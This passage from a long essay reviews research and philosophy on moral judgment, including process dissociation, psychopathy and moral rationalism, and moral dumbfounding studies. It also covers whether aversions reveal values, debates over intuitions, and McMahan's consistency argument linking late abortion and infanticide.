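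| | Rejects useful sacrifices | Rejects nearly pointless harms | U (concern for outcomes) | D (aversion to harm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Ben | 40% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.44 |

Ana dislikes causing harm but often overrides that dislike to save lives, while Ben accepts harm half the time even when it achieves almost nothing. They would score as equally utilitarian on an ordinary set of dilemmas.

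Patil and colleagues used this method in five further studies with about 2,100 people. Along with the CRT and questionnaires, they used games in which players do better by working out the game's structure than by repeating whatever worked last time. Together, these measures of reasoning were associated with a higher U but had no clear relation to D. The association with U was modest, and for several of the measures it was not significant on its own. However, Byrd and Conway (2019) found that skill at logic puzzles, unlike skill at arithmetic puzzles, was associated with both a higher U and a higher D.

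Psychopathic traits have the opposite profile. *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good*, a reply to Kahane's team co-written by Conway and Greene, reproduced many of the team's findings with the usual scoring. With process dissociation, antisocial traits were associated with a lower D but not a higher U. *Effects of Primary and Secondary Psychopathy on Deontological and Utilitarian Response Tendencies* also reports that students who scored high on the callous side of psychopathy were less likely to reject harm.

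These data count against the idea that good reasoners lose their moral aversions. Better reasoners seem to be about as averse to harming people as anyone else, but they give more weight to the lives they could save. People who have lost much of the aversion tend to be callous, and the dilemmas provide no evidence that they lost it by reasoning.

Kahane's team has kept part of its original point. Its later paper, *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, treats willingness to harm people for a good cause as separate from impartial concern for everyone. It cites research on people who gave a kidney to a stranger, a sacrifice that treats a stranger's welfare as seriously as one's own. These donors were unusually good at recognizing fear in other people's faces and had more empathic concern than average, so the people who do most for strangers don't seem to lack feeling for others.

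The character of the people who give an answer doesn't settle whether the answer is right, just as a thief can be right that a lock is weak. Bartels and Pizarro accept this, but they object to treating utilitarian answers as the mark of good moral judgment when callous people give them most readily. *Sometimes psychopaths get it right* (Paytas, 2014) defends the utilitarian answers against that objection.

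### What psychopaths know about morality

Psychopathy is a personality pattern that includes deceit, manipulation, disregard for rules, and a lack of empathy and remorse. It interests philosophers because people with it seem to have ordinary intelligence but lack ordinary moral aversions. The students in Bartels and Pizarro's study had only some traits of this kind, but psychologists have also studied offenders who meet the full clinical criteria.

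In *How Psychopaths Threaten Moral Rationalism* (2002), the philosopher Shaun Nichols used psychopaths to argue against *moral rationalism*, the view that morality comes from reason. Some rationalists, including Smith, add that anyone who judges an act to be wrong will be motivated to avoid it unless they are irrational. Nichols described to students a psychopathic criminal of normal intelligence who says he knows that hurting people is wrong but doesn't care. Most said that he really does understand that it is wrong. Nichols concluded that, on the ordinary concept of moral judgment, a person can judge an act to be wrong without being motivated to avoid it.

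Smith can answer that his claim allows for this man as long as the man is irrational, and the students' opinions don't show whether he is. Nichols therefore made a second argument, about what actual psychopaths can and can't do.

It relied on work by the psychologist James Blair. In 1995, Blair compared ten psychopaths in British secure hospitals with ten other patients who had also committed serious crimes. He asked them whether moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, and breaches of custom, such as talking in class, would be acceptable if the rules allowed them. Most people, including young children, say that hitting would still be wrong but talking would be fine. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* recounts that the psychopaths had trouble telling the two apart.

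Nichols asked which ability psychopaths lacked. They do well on tests of general intelligence and of working out what other people think, so neither seemed to be the missing ability. Autistic children often find it hard to work out what others believe, yet Blair found that they distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of custom. The obvious remaining difference was psychopaths' weak response to other people's distress. Nichols inferred that the capacity for moral judgment depends more on emotion than on reason.

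Blair's result may not be reliable enough for this purpose. His psychopaths called almost everything wrong whatever the rules were, instead of treating hitting as a mere breach of custom. They may have wanted to persuade the staff that they had reformed. Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) tried to remove this incentive in a study of 109 prisoners. They gave each prisoner a list of acts and told him how many of them other people had rated as morally wrong, so nobody could look good by condemning them all. A prisoner's overall psychopathy score then did not predict how well he picked out the moral wrongs, but some individual features of psychopathy did, as did intelligence.

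Research by Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser (2010) also suggests that psychopaths judge much as other people do. They gave sacrificial dilemmas to psychopaths, other offenders and people with no criminal record. All three groups thought it worse to cause harm by physical contact than from a distance, and the psychopaths' pattern of answers was the same as everyone else's. The researchers concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. But their group of psychopaths was small, and Bartels and Pizarro point out that offenders may give normal-looking answers because they fear the consequences of answering differently.

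A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, which gives a better idea of the size of any difference. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites one by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018) that found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgments. Psychopaths differ from other people far more in how they act than in the moral judgments they make.

The gap between what people judge acceptable and what they say they would do also appears within single studies. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students said whether each sacrifice was acceptable and whether they would carry it out. Those with more psychopathic traits were more willing to carry it out but no more likely to call it acceptable. Kahane and colleagues similarly found that psychopathic traits predicted willingness to act even among people who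 judged the act equally wrong. But *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, describes a study suggesting that people high in psychopathy differ from others both in what they find acceptable themselves and in what they think society would accept.

If psychopaths do know what is wrong, that is less of a problem for Pearce's view than it may seem, because his view is about knowing what suffering feels like. A person can know that stabbing is wrong and that it hurts without vividly imagining the pain. The evidence is a bigger problem for the view that correct moral beliefs produce good conduct without help from emotion.

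### Whether psychopaths reason badly

Rationalists can reply, as the philosopher Heidi Maibom does in *Moral Unreason* (2005), that Nichols was wrong to call psychopaths' reasoning intact. She argues that psychopaths are poor at practical reasoning, which includes holding on to a goal, noticing when a plan is failing and changing course. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley had recorded such failures in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941). His list of a psychopath's typical features includes good intelligence and the absence of irrational thinking, but also poor judgment, failure to learn from experience and failure to follow any life plan.

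Joseph Newman, Mark Patterson and David Kosson (1987) showed the problem in a laboratory card game. Prisoners played for small sums of money, one card at a time, and could stop whenever they liked. Nine of the first ten cards won, eight of the next ten, and so on until every card lost. A sensible player would stop about halfway. Psychopathic prisoners played much longer than the others and lost more money. But when the experimenters showed them a running record of their results and made them wait five seconds after each card, they stopped about as early as everyone else.

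The players wanted the money, so continuing to play was instrumentally irrational by their own standards, and a Humean can criticize it as readily as Smith can. The effect of the pause suggests that the psychopaths could understand the odds but didn't focus on them while pursuing a reward. Maibom can argue that similarly narrow attention keeps them from considering the people they hurt.

It is less clear that poor reasoning explains psychopaths' indifference. The standard clinical checklist for psychopathy includes impulsiveness and a lack of realistic long-term goals, as well as callousness and lack of remorse. People who score high on it will therefore tend to plan badly partly because of how clinicians define the condition. Impulsiveness is associated mainly with the antisocial part of the checklist and less with the callous part. Prison samples add to the problem, since callous people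 who plan well are more likely to stay out of prison.

Many people also plan badly without being callous. A compulsive gambler may keep playing a losing game, much as Newman's prisoners did, and then feel terrible about what his gambling has done to his family. This suggests that failing to abandon a losing behavior isn't enough to make someone indifferent to others.

A weak emotional response could also explain both problems. People learn to avoid a losing choice partly because losing feels bad, and they learn to avoid hurting others partly because seeing distress feels bad. Blair has proposed such an explanation, based on poor functioning of the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear. On his account, psychopaths may reason badly about their own interests and care little about other people's, although neither failing causes the other. Maibom would need evidence that better reasoning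 makes psychopaths care more about others. The five-second pause improved the prisoners' performance in Newman's card task, but he and his colleagues did not test whether it changed how the prisoners treated other people.

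## Whether a strong aversion shows what a person values

Psychopaths can often recognize that an act is wrong while feeling little aversion to it. Other people sometimes have the opposite problem, because they are strongly averse to an act but can't say what is wrong with it. The LessWrong commenter who wrote about harming babies thought that such a person might simply value babies' safety. The reasoning has three steps:

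1. I am strongly averse to something.
2. I have looked for a reason to object to it and found none that survives criticism.
3. So I must object to it for its own sake.

Concluding from a strong aversion that a person holds a particular value is an inference to the best explanation, like a medical diagnosis. The conclusion is uncertain, and its strength depends on what else could produce the aversion.

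### Rival explanations

Psychologists have used a story in which a car kills a family's dog, and the family cooks and eats it. Suppose Clara finds this appalling but has no answer when a friend points out that the dog was already dead and the meal harmed nobody. She may object to eating pets in itself, but her reaction has at least four other possible explanations.

Clara may have a reason she hasn't been able to put into words, for example that the family betrayed an animal that trusted them. She would then object to eating the dog only because it was a betrayal. Her parents may have taught her as a child never to eat an animal she found dead, and she may still follow that rule when the meat is safe. She may feel disgust, as she would at eating a clean, well-cooked rat, even though she doesn't think eating the rat is wrong. Or she may fear that her neighbors would blame her if she defended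 the family.

Each explanation suggests a test. Clara's friend can help her spell out possible reasons and change the story until none of them applies. Clara can give her opinion where nobody will learn of it. She can think about the story until it no longer disgusts her, and she can make sure the meat was safe. If her aversion remains after a test, that explanation becomes less likely and the others more likely.

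The table illustrates this with invented numbers. It assumes that exactly one of the five explanations is true. It also assumes that an aversion with the cause under test would survive only one time in five, while any other aversion would always survive.

| Clara's aversion has survived | Valued for its own sake | Unstated reason | Fear of blame | Disgust | Learned caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
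| No tests yet | 20% | 30% | 15% | 15% | 20% |
| The search for reasons | 26% | 8% | 20% | 20% | 26% |
| Privacy as well | 31% | 9% | 5% | 23% | 31% |
| Getting used to the idea as well | 38% | 12% | 6% | 6% | 38% |
| Proof that the meat was safe as well | 56% | 17% | 8% | 8% | 11% |

The first step cuts the 30 percent for an unstated reason to a fifth, or 6. The five numbers now add up to 76 instead of 100, so the probability that Clara objects for its own sake is 20/76, or about 26 percent. The later steps work the same way.

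After four tests, an intrinsic value is more likely than not but far from certain. If its probability had started at 5 percent, the same tests would have raised it only to about 21 percent. An explanation nobody thought of would lower the probability further.

The example also treats the explanations as exclusive, which they often aren't. A boy who first shares his toys because his parents insist may come to care about fairness for its own sake. Fear of blame explains how he got the habit, but it doesn't show what he values now. Testing what would change an aversion today is therefore more useful than explaining where it came from.

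One test is whether the person would want to lose the aversion. A medical student who feels sick at the sight of blood would gladly take a pill that removed the feeling. A father would refuse a pill that made him indifferent to his baby's safety, because he would then protect the baby less. Refusing the pill is evidence that the aversion serves something the person values. It doesn't show that the person values the aversion for its own sake, since people also want to keep a useful fear of heights.

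The scope of an aversion is also evidence of whether it reflects a value. The LessWrong commenter described an aversion to anyone harming babies anywhere, and fear of blame can't easily explain why people would mind what strangers do in secret. By contrast, the father who can't tear up his child's photograph may not care whether other parents tear up theirs.

### Verdicts without reasons

The best-known study of people in Clara's position is *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000). The researchers interviewed about 30 students at the University of Virginia. One of their stories was about Julie and Mark, adult siblings who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, and feel closer afterwards. When students objected, an interviewer playing devil's advocate pointed to whichever detail of the story answered the objection. At the start, 20 percent thought the siblings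 had done nothing wrong, and by the end 32 percent did. The others still thought it was wrong, and many admitted they couldn't explain why. The researchers called it "moral dumbfounding" when someone is puzzled but stubbornly keeps a moral judgment without reasons to support it.

*The causal cognition of wrong doing* recounts that the researchers also asked students to drink juice in which a sterilized cockroach had been dipped, and to sign away their souls. They expected students to refuse without being able to say why. It is risky to infer a terminal value directly from an unexplained aversion like this. A student who refuses the juice need not value the purity of juice for its own sake, because disgust is enough to explain the refusal.

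People also differ in how they react to running out of reasons. In an interview with Sommers (2005), Haidt said that some students were flustered and kept searching, while others were "comfortably dumbfounded" and calmly repeated that the act was just wrong. He linked this difference to how much people feel they need to think things through. But we would also expect someone reporting a terminal value to be calm.

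Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that most of these students had reasons all along. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the siblings keeping their secret, but only 25 for their relationship being unharmed and 20 for there being no bad consequences for them or those close to them.

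The researchers repeated the interview with 28 other students, and 21 of them condemned the siblings. The interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of the students who heard this changed their verdict, and 15 of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt that the act was wrong. Yet all 21 said they could not believe that the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out this mismatch to 17 of them, all 17 agreed that they should not have dropped their reasons. Most explained that they had felt pressured, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if there were no harm.

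In a third study, of 53 students, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who really had no reason to object. Only 14 students both believed the act was harmless and thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of these had condemned the siblings. In interviews, one withdrew her verdict, one gave up the principle about harm, and one said he had only been reporting what society thinks. The fourth kept his verdict and could not, or would not, resolve the conflict.

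If this is right, step 2 of the inference often fails because people do have a reason but have wrongly given it up or haven't expressed it. But the third study probably undercounts people without reasons. The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* object that Royzman's team didn't test the original researchers' prediction of more dumbfounding about harmless acts than harmful ones.

A more basic objection, from Cillian McHugh and colleagues, is that agreeing with a reason doesn't mean that one's verdict depends on it. Their paper *Reasons or Rationalisations* gives the example of a man who declines to go swimming because getting changed and dried is too much effort. When his friend adds that a surfing competition will make the beach crowded, he replies, "Yeah exactly!", although he had already decided not to go before hearing this reason.

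In the largest of their studies, 502 people read the story online, went through the usual counterarguments, and then chose one of three answers: there was nothing wrong with the act, it was wrong and they could give a reason, or it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. The researchers counted the 88 people who chose the last answer, about 18 percent, as dumbfounded. When they excluded everyone who endorsed a relevant principle, as Royzman's team had done, 84 people remained, of whom 9 were dumbfounded.

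McHugh and colleagues thought that this excluded too many people. Of the 125 participants who saw nothing wrong with what the siblings did, 66 had also endorsed a principle that supposedly explained why people condemn it. They therefore excluded people only if they had also mentioned the principle in their own words. To be excluded on the basis of the harm principle, people also had to apply it consistently to risky activities such as boxing and contact sports. By this standard, 69 of the remaining 345 people, or 20 percent, were dumbfounded.

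The boxing test seems too strict. Someone can object to a risk to a family without objecting to a risk that boxers accept for their sport, and McHugh and colleagues allow that people may rely on narrower principles about harm. But even with Royzman's stricter exclusions, some people were still dumbfounded, so a minority do seem to keep a verdict they can't give a reason for.

The size of this minority depends on what counts as a reason. In two earlier computer-based studies, reported in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) found rates of 20 and 16 percent when they counted only people who admitted having no reason, and 32 and 24 percent when they also counted people who wrote things like "it's just wrong". Royzman's team reads such remarks as clumsy statements of a moral rule. The remarks could also be accurate reports of a terminal value, since a person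 who objects to something for its own sake has no further reason to give.

McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, looked for dumbfounding outside the West. About half of the 42 Chinese students and half of the 181 Indian participants gave a dumbfounded answer to at least one of four stories. Among the Indian participants, the rate was lowest for the story of a man who steals a drug to save his wife (11 percent), as Haidt would expect. But it was highest for the footbridge case (26 percent), followed by cannibalism (24 percent) and incest (18 percent).

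The footbridge result bears on whether an aversion shows what a person values, because it suggests that people who say they can't think of a reason to object may still have one. A quarter of participants said they couldn't think of a reason to object to pushing the man, although pushing him kills him, which is a very strong reason. They may have meant that they had no answer to the argument that five lives outweigh one.

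Learned habit is another possible explanation. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* proposes that people learn to classify taboo acts as wrong without ever discussing them. When incest comes up, they express disgust and change the subject, so they become very sure that it is wrong without learning reasons that might support that judgment. Similarly, many people know that a word is rude without knowing why.

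### Values that seem beyond price

An aversion can look like a terminal value because the person won't trade it for anything. Psychologists call a value *protected* if a person says that no benefit would justify giving it up. For example, someone might say that it is always wrong to let a species die out, no matter what saving it would require.

Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, found that people who say no benefit could justify violating a value often don't mean it literally. Many participants became less absolute when asked to think of counterexamples, cases where the benefit might be great enough. Participants were also more willing to accept a trade-off when the harm was small or unlikely. Similarly, parents may say that nothing matters more than their child's safety but still drive the child to the cinema.

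People may use such strong language partly because comparing some things with money looks bad. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a research review, notes that people who see an issue in moral terms regard trade-offs about it as impermissible or taboo. People may therefore refuse to name a price partly because they fear blame.

Still, a value can be terminal even if the person who holds it admits exceptions. Someone may care about rare frogs for their own sake yet let them die out to save a city. Similarly, someone who admits that killing a baby could be justified to save a village may still value babies for their own sake. Baron and Leshner tested whether people's values are absolute, not whether people hold them for their own sake.

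### Disgust

Haidt argued that a flash of revulsion can make people condemn incest. If so, disgust from another source might also make their moral judgments harsher. In some tests of this idea, researchers released a foul smell or seated participants at a filthy desk before asking them how wrong various acts were.

Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 such studies, including unpublished ones. On average, disgust made judgments harsher by 0.11 standard deviations. This means a random person from the disgusted group would be harsher than a random person from the other group about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if disgust made no difference. The effect was largest when tastes or smells caused the disgust. But studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, and when Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, the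 average effect disappeared.

This is good evidence that disgust from an unrelated source has little effect on moral judgment. It is weaker evidence about disgust at the act itself, which these experiments didn't vary. In Royzman and colleagues' third study, students who found the siblings' act more disgusting were more likely to condemn it, but disgust no longer predicted condemnation once the researchers accounted for whether students believed that the relationship would be unharmed. Doubts about the story seem to explain more of the students' verdicts than disgust does, although with 53 students the study could easily have missed a modest effect of disgust.

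These results make disgust a less likely explanation for Clara's objection to eating dogs than Haidt's theory would suggest. But they also make it more likely that she has an unstated reason, so they don't necessarily support the idea that she objects to eating dogs in itself.

### Urges that are not values

Even an aversion with no other explanation might not express a value. In *Free Agency* (1975), the American philosopher Gary Watson imagined a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. She sees nothing good in drowning the child, not even some good that other considerations outweigh. The urge motivates her even though it doesn't reflect anything she values.

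Watson held that a person's values are the aims they would describe, when calm and not deceiving themselves, as part of a good and defensible life. An aversion can fail this test as easily as an urge can. A man who has left a strict religion may still be unable to eat pork, even though he sees nothing wrong with it and hopes his children won't share the aversion. The person in the LessWrong comment is different, because someone who has lost every argument about babies may still calmly think that nobody should harm them.

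But people's calm descriptions of their values can be wrong. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that Jim is someone's property and that helping him is theft, so he feels guilty and sets out to turn Jim in. When he meets men hunting for runaway slaves, he can't go through with it and lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he blames himself for being weak.

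In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out that all the arguments Huck can think of are on one side, with only sympathy for Jim on the other. Bennett thought Huck's moral principles were bad and his sympathy good, and that people should use their sympathies to check their principles. He contrasted Huck with the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler, who treated sympathy for his victims as a weakness to overcome for the sake of his principles.

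Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). On her reading, spending time with Jim leads Huck to see him as a person like himself, although Huck never puts this conclusion into words. He is reluctant to betray Jim for the same reason that betraying him would be wrong, so his reluctance is more than soft-heartedness and shows what he cares about better than the principles he recites.

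By Watson's standard, Huck's values would be those of a slaveholding town, since those are the values he would describe in a cool moment. Arpaly's reading suggests looking at what a feeling responds to and how it fits with the rest of a person's life. Huck's reluctance grows as he gets to know Jim, and it fits with his pleasure in Jim's company and his shame after playing a cruel trick on him. The mother's urge comes when she is exhausted, and it conflicts with almost everything else she feels and does for her child.

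In *Knowing What One Wants* (2009), the philosopher Krista Lawlor describes how people can use such evidence about themselves. She imagines a woman, Katherine, who wonders whether she wants another child. Katherine notices that she lingers over memories of holding a newborn and feels something like envy when an acquaintance announces a pregnancy. Lawlor calls such thoughts and feelings "internal promptings". Katherine asks what is causing them and tries out the answer that she wants another child. If that answer is right, she may feel that the question is settled. If it is wrong, conflicting promptings will probably continue.

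In Lawlor's account, people infer their own desires from evidence, and they can be mistaken, as with any inference. Katherine's memories might come from missing the years when her son was small, which another baby wouldn't bring back. Her sense that the question is settled might only be relief at having an answer. She can reduce these risks by collecting different kinds of promptings, such as how she feels when she imagines a year of broken sleep.

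If someone who is averse to harming babies is also glad to hear that a sick baby has recovered, gives money to a children's hospital, and would be sorry to stop caring about babies, a value explains all of this. An aversion that appears only in arguments about infanticide is much weaker evidence of such a value.

### Evidence about what is right

Even if the person in the LessWrong comment values babies' safety for its own sake, that doesn't show that harming babies is wrong. Huck's neighbors sincerely valued their social order, and that didn't make slavery right. Philosophers like Street think a person's reasons come from their values, so learning what someone values also settles much of what they have reason to do. Anyone who thinks moral truths don't depend on what people value needs a moral intuition to be evidence of something beyond the person who has it.

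The Australian philosopher Peter Singer has long doubted moral intuitions about particular cases. In 1974 he suggested assuming that they come from discarded religions, warped views of sex, or customs that once helped groups survive. If so, he wrote, "it would be best to forget all about our particular moral judgments". He prefers to start from general principles, such as giving equal weight to everyone's interests.

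Greene uses his two-process theory to support this view. In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), he argued that people who condemn an act despite its good results often find their principles only afterwards. Most people would flip a switch to divert a trolley, killing one person to save five, but would not push someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley and save the five. Greene thinks much of this difference comes from the idea of using physical force on someone close by, which seems irrelevant to whether the act is right. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), he compared emotional reactions to a camera's automatic settings. He argued that these reactions work well in situations like those that shaped them, but that it would be a miracle if they also worked for new problems.

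The philosopher Selim Berker replied in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that the claim that physical force shouldn't affect our moral verdicts is itself a moral intuition. Psychology can show only that force does affect them. Greene's comparison with a camera also doesn't obviously discredit the aversion to killing babies, because people have always had experience with babies. Singer could answer that over that time evolution selected for feelings that helped children survive, whether or not those feelings were correct.

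McMahan (2013), in *Moral Intuition*, defends starting from intuitions. The usual method is *reflective equilibrium*, a term from the American philosopher John Rawls. People begin with their intuitions about particular cases and discard those that clearly come from prejudice or self-interest. They then look for principles that would explain the rest. When a principle and an intuition conflict, they revise whichever is less credible, and continue until their principles and intuitions fit together.

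In an example from Jeff McMahan, it seems worse to kill a dog than a mouse, perhaps because the dog loses more by dying. This suggests the principle that killing is worse when the victim loses more. But the principle also implies that it is worse to kill a young adult than an old one, and most people think these killings are equally wrong. They have to either restrict the principle, for example to animals, and explain why people are different, or give up the intuition about age.

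Many philosophers think that beliefs gain support in this process only by fitting together. McMahan disagrees, because he thinks some convictions are too strong to give up just for a tidier system. He regards intuitions as signs of deeper values, which give them their authority. People have to discover those values through particular cases, just as linguists work out a language's grammar from sentences its speakers find acceptable.

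The comparison with grammar is a good reason to think that intuitions reveal what people value, but a weaker reason to think they reveal what is right. A linguist who works out the rules of English has discovered something about English speakers, and there is no further question of whether English is correct. McMahan says the method may uncover either what people already believed or truths they didn't know. To support the second possibility, he points to intuitions that neither evolution nor self-interest seems to explain, such as the early abolitionists' conviction that slavery was wrong. Such convictions often spread, and people later regard them as progress. But they might come from ordinary sympathy applied to more people, and evolution can explain sympathy.

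In *Revisionary Intuitionism* (2008), Michael Huemer takes a position between Singer's and McMahan's. He thinks that all moral knowledge rests on intuitions, but that many of them are unreliable. He distinguishes two ways a belief can lose support. A *rebutting defeater* is evidence that the belief is false, while an *undercutting defeater* is only a reason not to trust whatever led to it. If a woman learns that the thermometer that showed she had a fever is broken, she loses her reason to think she has a fever, but gains no reason to think she is well. Similarly, evidence that culture or evolution produced the intuition against incest would undercut that intuition without showing that incest is permissible.

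Street argued that reflection can't remove such distortions, because people can only test suspect judgments against other suspect judgments. Huemer replies with a story about six witnesses to a robbery. Two separately report the same license plate, and the other four each report a different one. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but the number that two agree on is probably right, because they are unlikely to have made the same mistake by chance. Moral intuitions that fit together could deserve trust for the same reason.

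This works only if the witnesses didn't influence one another. If evolution gave everyone the same bias, we would expect people to agree even if they were all wrong. So Huemer also recommends distrusting intuitions that favor oneself, one's culture, or behavior that helps one's genes spread. Abstract principles are less exposed to these biases, but people often accept them after thinking only of typical cases. For example, it sounds obvious that an effect would not have occurred without its cause, until one imagines two assassins firing at the same victim. The first bullet to arrive causes the death, but the second would have killed him anyway.

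Huemer most trusts what he calls *formal* intuitions, which limit how judgments can fit together without calling anything good or bad. One is that if two acts are each wrong, doing both is wrong. Suppose one act takes 1 unit of well-being from Ann and gives 2 to Bob, and another takes 1 from Bob and gives 2 to Ann. Someone who thinks it wrong to harm one person for a slightly greater benefit to another may have to condemn each act. Yet doing both leaves Ann and Bob each 1 unit better off. Huemer thinks such conflicts might justify giving up a widespread intuition about harm, though he grants that its defenders have possible replies. They could say that the second act is no longer wrong if one also does the first.

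Huemer uses Singer's treatment of infanticide as a model for handling a suspect intuition. Singer suggests that evolution made people protective of babies and that babies' small and helpless appearance stirs emotion. He adds that other societies accepted the killing of deformed infants, as did Plato, Aristotle and Seneca. Huemer concludes that the intuition against infanticide is a strong candidate for bias and should count for little against an otherwise good moral theory.

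If evolution made humans protective of babies, it probably did so partly by making them care about babies, so this evolutionary explanation makes it more likely that the aversion expresses a real value. A mother who learns why she loves her child has no reason to doubt that she does, though she may have lost some of her evidence that everyone else ought to care about the child too.

Trusting intuitions doesn't guarantee a conventional verdict on infanticide either. McMahan notes that philosophers who tried to make common intuitions consistent have ended up defending very unpopular conclusions, including that infanticide can be permissible in various circumstances. They reached these conclusions by giving weight to other widely shared intuitions about why killing is wrong and what a victim loses by dying.

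## When a moral question can test rationality

Jeff McMahan and Robert George have both spent their careers on moral argument, yet McMahan thinks infanticide may occasionally be permissible and George thinks people should openly call that opinion madness. Skilled reasoners evidently don't all reach the same answer. An answer could still be weak evidence of skill if good reasoners give it more often than bad ones do.

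### What a verdict can reveal

In an example with invented numbers, half the people in a group reason carefully and half carelessly. In each half, 5 percent think that only self-aware beings have a right to life, which excludes newborns. Everyone else values newborns for their own sake.

If people's answers depend only on their values, the same share of careful and careless reasoners, say 5 percent, will defend infanticide. A defense then has a likelihood ratio of 5/5, or 1, so a tester who hears one learns nothing about how carefully the speaker reasons.

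Now suppose that careful reasoning makes some difference. Among people who tie the right to life to self-awareness, 90 percent of careful reasoners but only 60 percent of careless ones notice that this view permits infanticide and say so. If 5 percent of each group holds the view, then 4.5 percent of all careful reasoners and 3 percent of all careless ones defend infanticide, a ratio of 1.5.

Some people may also defend infanticide because they are callous or enjoy shocking others. If another 3 percent of the careless reasoners do this, the ratio falls to 4.5/6, or 0.75, and a defense becomes slight evidence of carelessness.

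| What affects the answers | Careful people who defend infanticide | Careless people who defend it | Chance that a defender is careful | Chance that a refuser is careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values only | 5% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Values and reasoning | 4.5% | 3% | 60% | 49.6% |
| Values, reasoning and callousness | 4.5% | 6% | 43% | 50.4% |

The tester again learns almost nothing from a refusal. Measured effects can be about this small. In Royzman, Landy and Goodwin's study of judgments about siblings kissing, people who solved all three reflection puzzles were roughly 1.8 times as likely to give the more permissive answer as people who solved none.

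The tester can learn much more by first asking what the person values. In the second version of the example, among people who tie the right to life to self-awareness, 10 percent of the careful ones and 40 percent of the careless ones still refuse to defend infanticide. Once the tester knows that someone holds this view, a refusal lowers the chance that the person is careful from 50 to 20 percent, because careless people refuse four times as often. A refusal from someone who values newborns for their own sake is still no evidence either way.

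A tester who skips this step is likely to grade people by the tester's own values. If only values affect the answers, DonGeddis would pass 5 people in every 100 and a tester who agreed with George would pass the other 95, so each test would measure agreement with the tester.

### The argument from abortion to infanticide

A *verdict test* grades people on their conclusion. A *consistency test* asks whether all their beliefs could be true together, so it judges them by beliefs they already hold. DonGeddis's argument works better as a consistency test, and McMahan (2013), in *Infanticide and moral consistency*, develops a careful version of it. At its center are four claims that can't all be true:

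1. It is sometimes permissible to kill a viable fetus, meaning one that could survive outside the womb, because it has a serious abnormality.
2. It is never permissible to kill a newborn for that reason.
3. A viable fetus and a newborn of the same age can differ only in where they are.
4. Where a being is can't by itself determine whether it is permissible to kill it.

Suppose a fetus at 30 weeks has a serious abnormality and aborting it would be permissible. A baby just born at 30 weeks could have the same abnormality and be equally developed. If location makes no difference, killing the baby must also be permissible, which contradicts the second claim.

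Logic alone can't determine which claim to give up. One commenter who answered DonGeddis rejected late abortion, and would allow abortion freely until about 12 weeks of pregnancy but after 24 weeks only to save the woman's life. McMahan thinks it reasonable to doubt late abortion first, because opposition to infanticide is more widespread and more stable across cultures. The philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Francesca Minerva instead argued that killing a newborn could be permissible in all the circumstances where abortion would be.

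Others deny that the fetus and the newborn differ only in location, since the fetus is also using a woman's body. McMahan answers that the woman's right to control her body justifies removing the fetus, and that after viability doctors can usually do this without killing it. Her right would justify killing it only if a live delivery would burden her too much.

One could also hold that birth matters in itself. McMahan finds this absurd and points to a 2003 US law against "partial-birth" abortion. If the fetus is coming out feet first, the law prohibits killing it once it has emerged past its navel. He thinks it is silly to suppose that anything morally important depends on whether the navel is visible.

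People can respond to the argument in opposite ways without reasoning badly. Suppose that Nora and Omar are both certain that location makes no difference. They therefore conclude that it is sometimes permissible to kill both viable fetuses and newborns because of an abnormality, or that it is never permissible to kill either. Before hearing the argument, Nora was 90 percent sure that such abortions are sometimes permissible and 60 percent sure that killing a newborn never is. Omar was 60 percent sure about abortion and 90 percent sure about newborns. If their two beliefs were independent, the odds that both kinds of killing are sometimes permissible are now:

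Nora: (0.9 × 0.4) to (0.1 × 0.6), or 6 to 1

Omar: (0.6 × 0.1) to (0.4 × 0.9), or 1 to 6

Nora and Omar both began by thinking that late abortion is probably permissible and infanticide probably isn't, and both used the same rule. Yet Nora is now about 86 percent sure that infanticide is sometimes permissible, and Omar about 14 percent. She accepts the argument's conclusion, while he rejects it and infers that a premise is false. Both should pass a consistency test, but someone who understands the argument, agrees with every step, and still believes all four claims should fail it.

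### Pressing the argument further

Omar now gives newborns and viable fetuses the same moral status as adults, and he may think this makes him consistent. McMahan replies that his view conflicts with what nearly everyone believes about animals. Most people would allow surgeons to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save a child. When McMahan asks his students why a chimpanzee counts for less than a person, they mention abilities such as self-consciousness and language. But an adult chimpanzee surpasses a newborn in every mental ability the newborn has.

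The students then say that a newborn has the potential to develop these abilities. McMahan tells them about experiments in which years of intensive training gave some chimpanzees the minds of four-year-old children. He asks whether chimpanzees with this potential have always had the moral status of people. Most students think not, and McMahan admits that he made the experiments up.

His trick tests consistency well because the students have to apply their principle to a case on which they have no ready opinion. This separates their views on potential from their feelings about babies.

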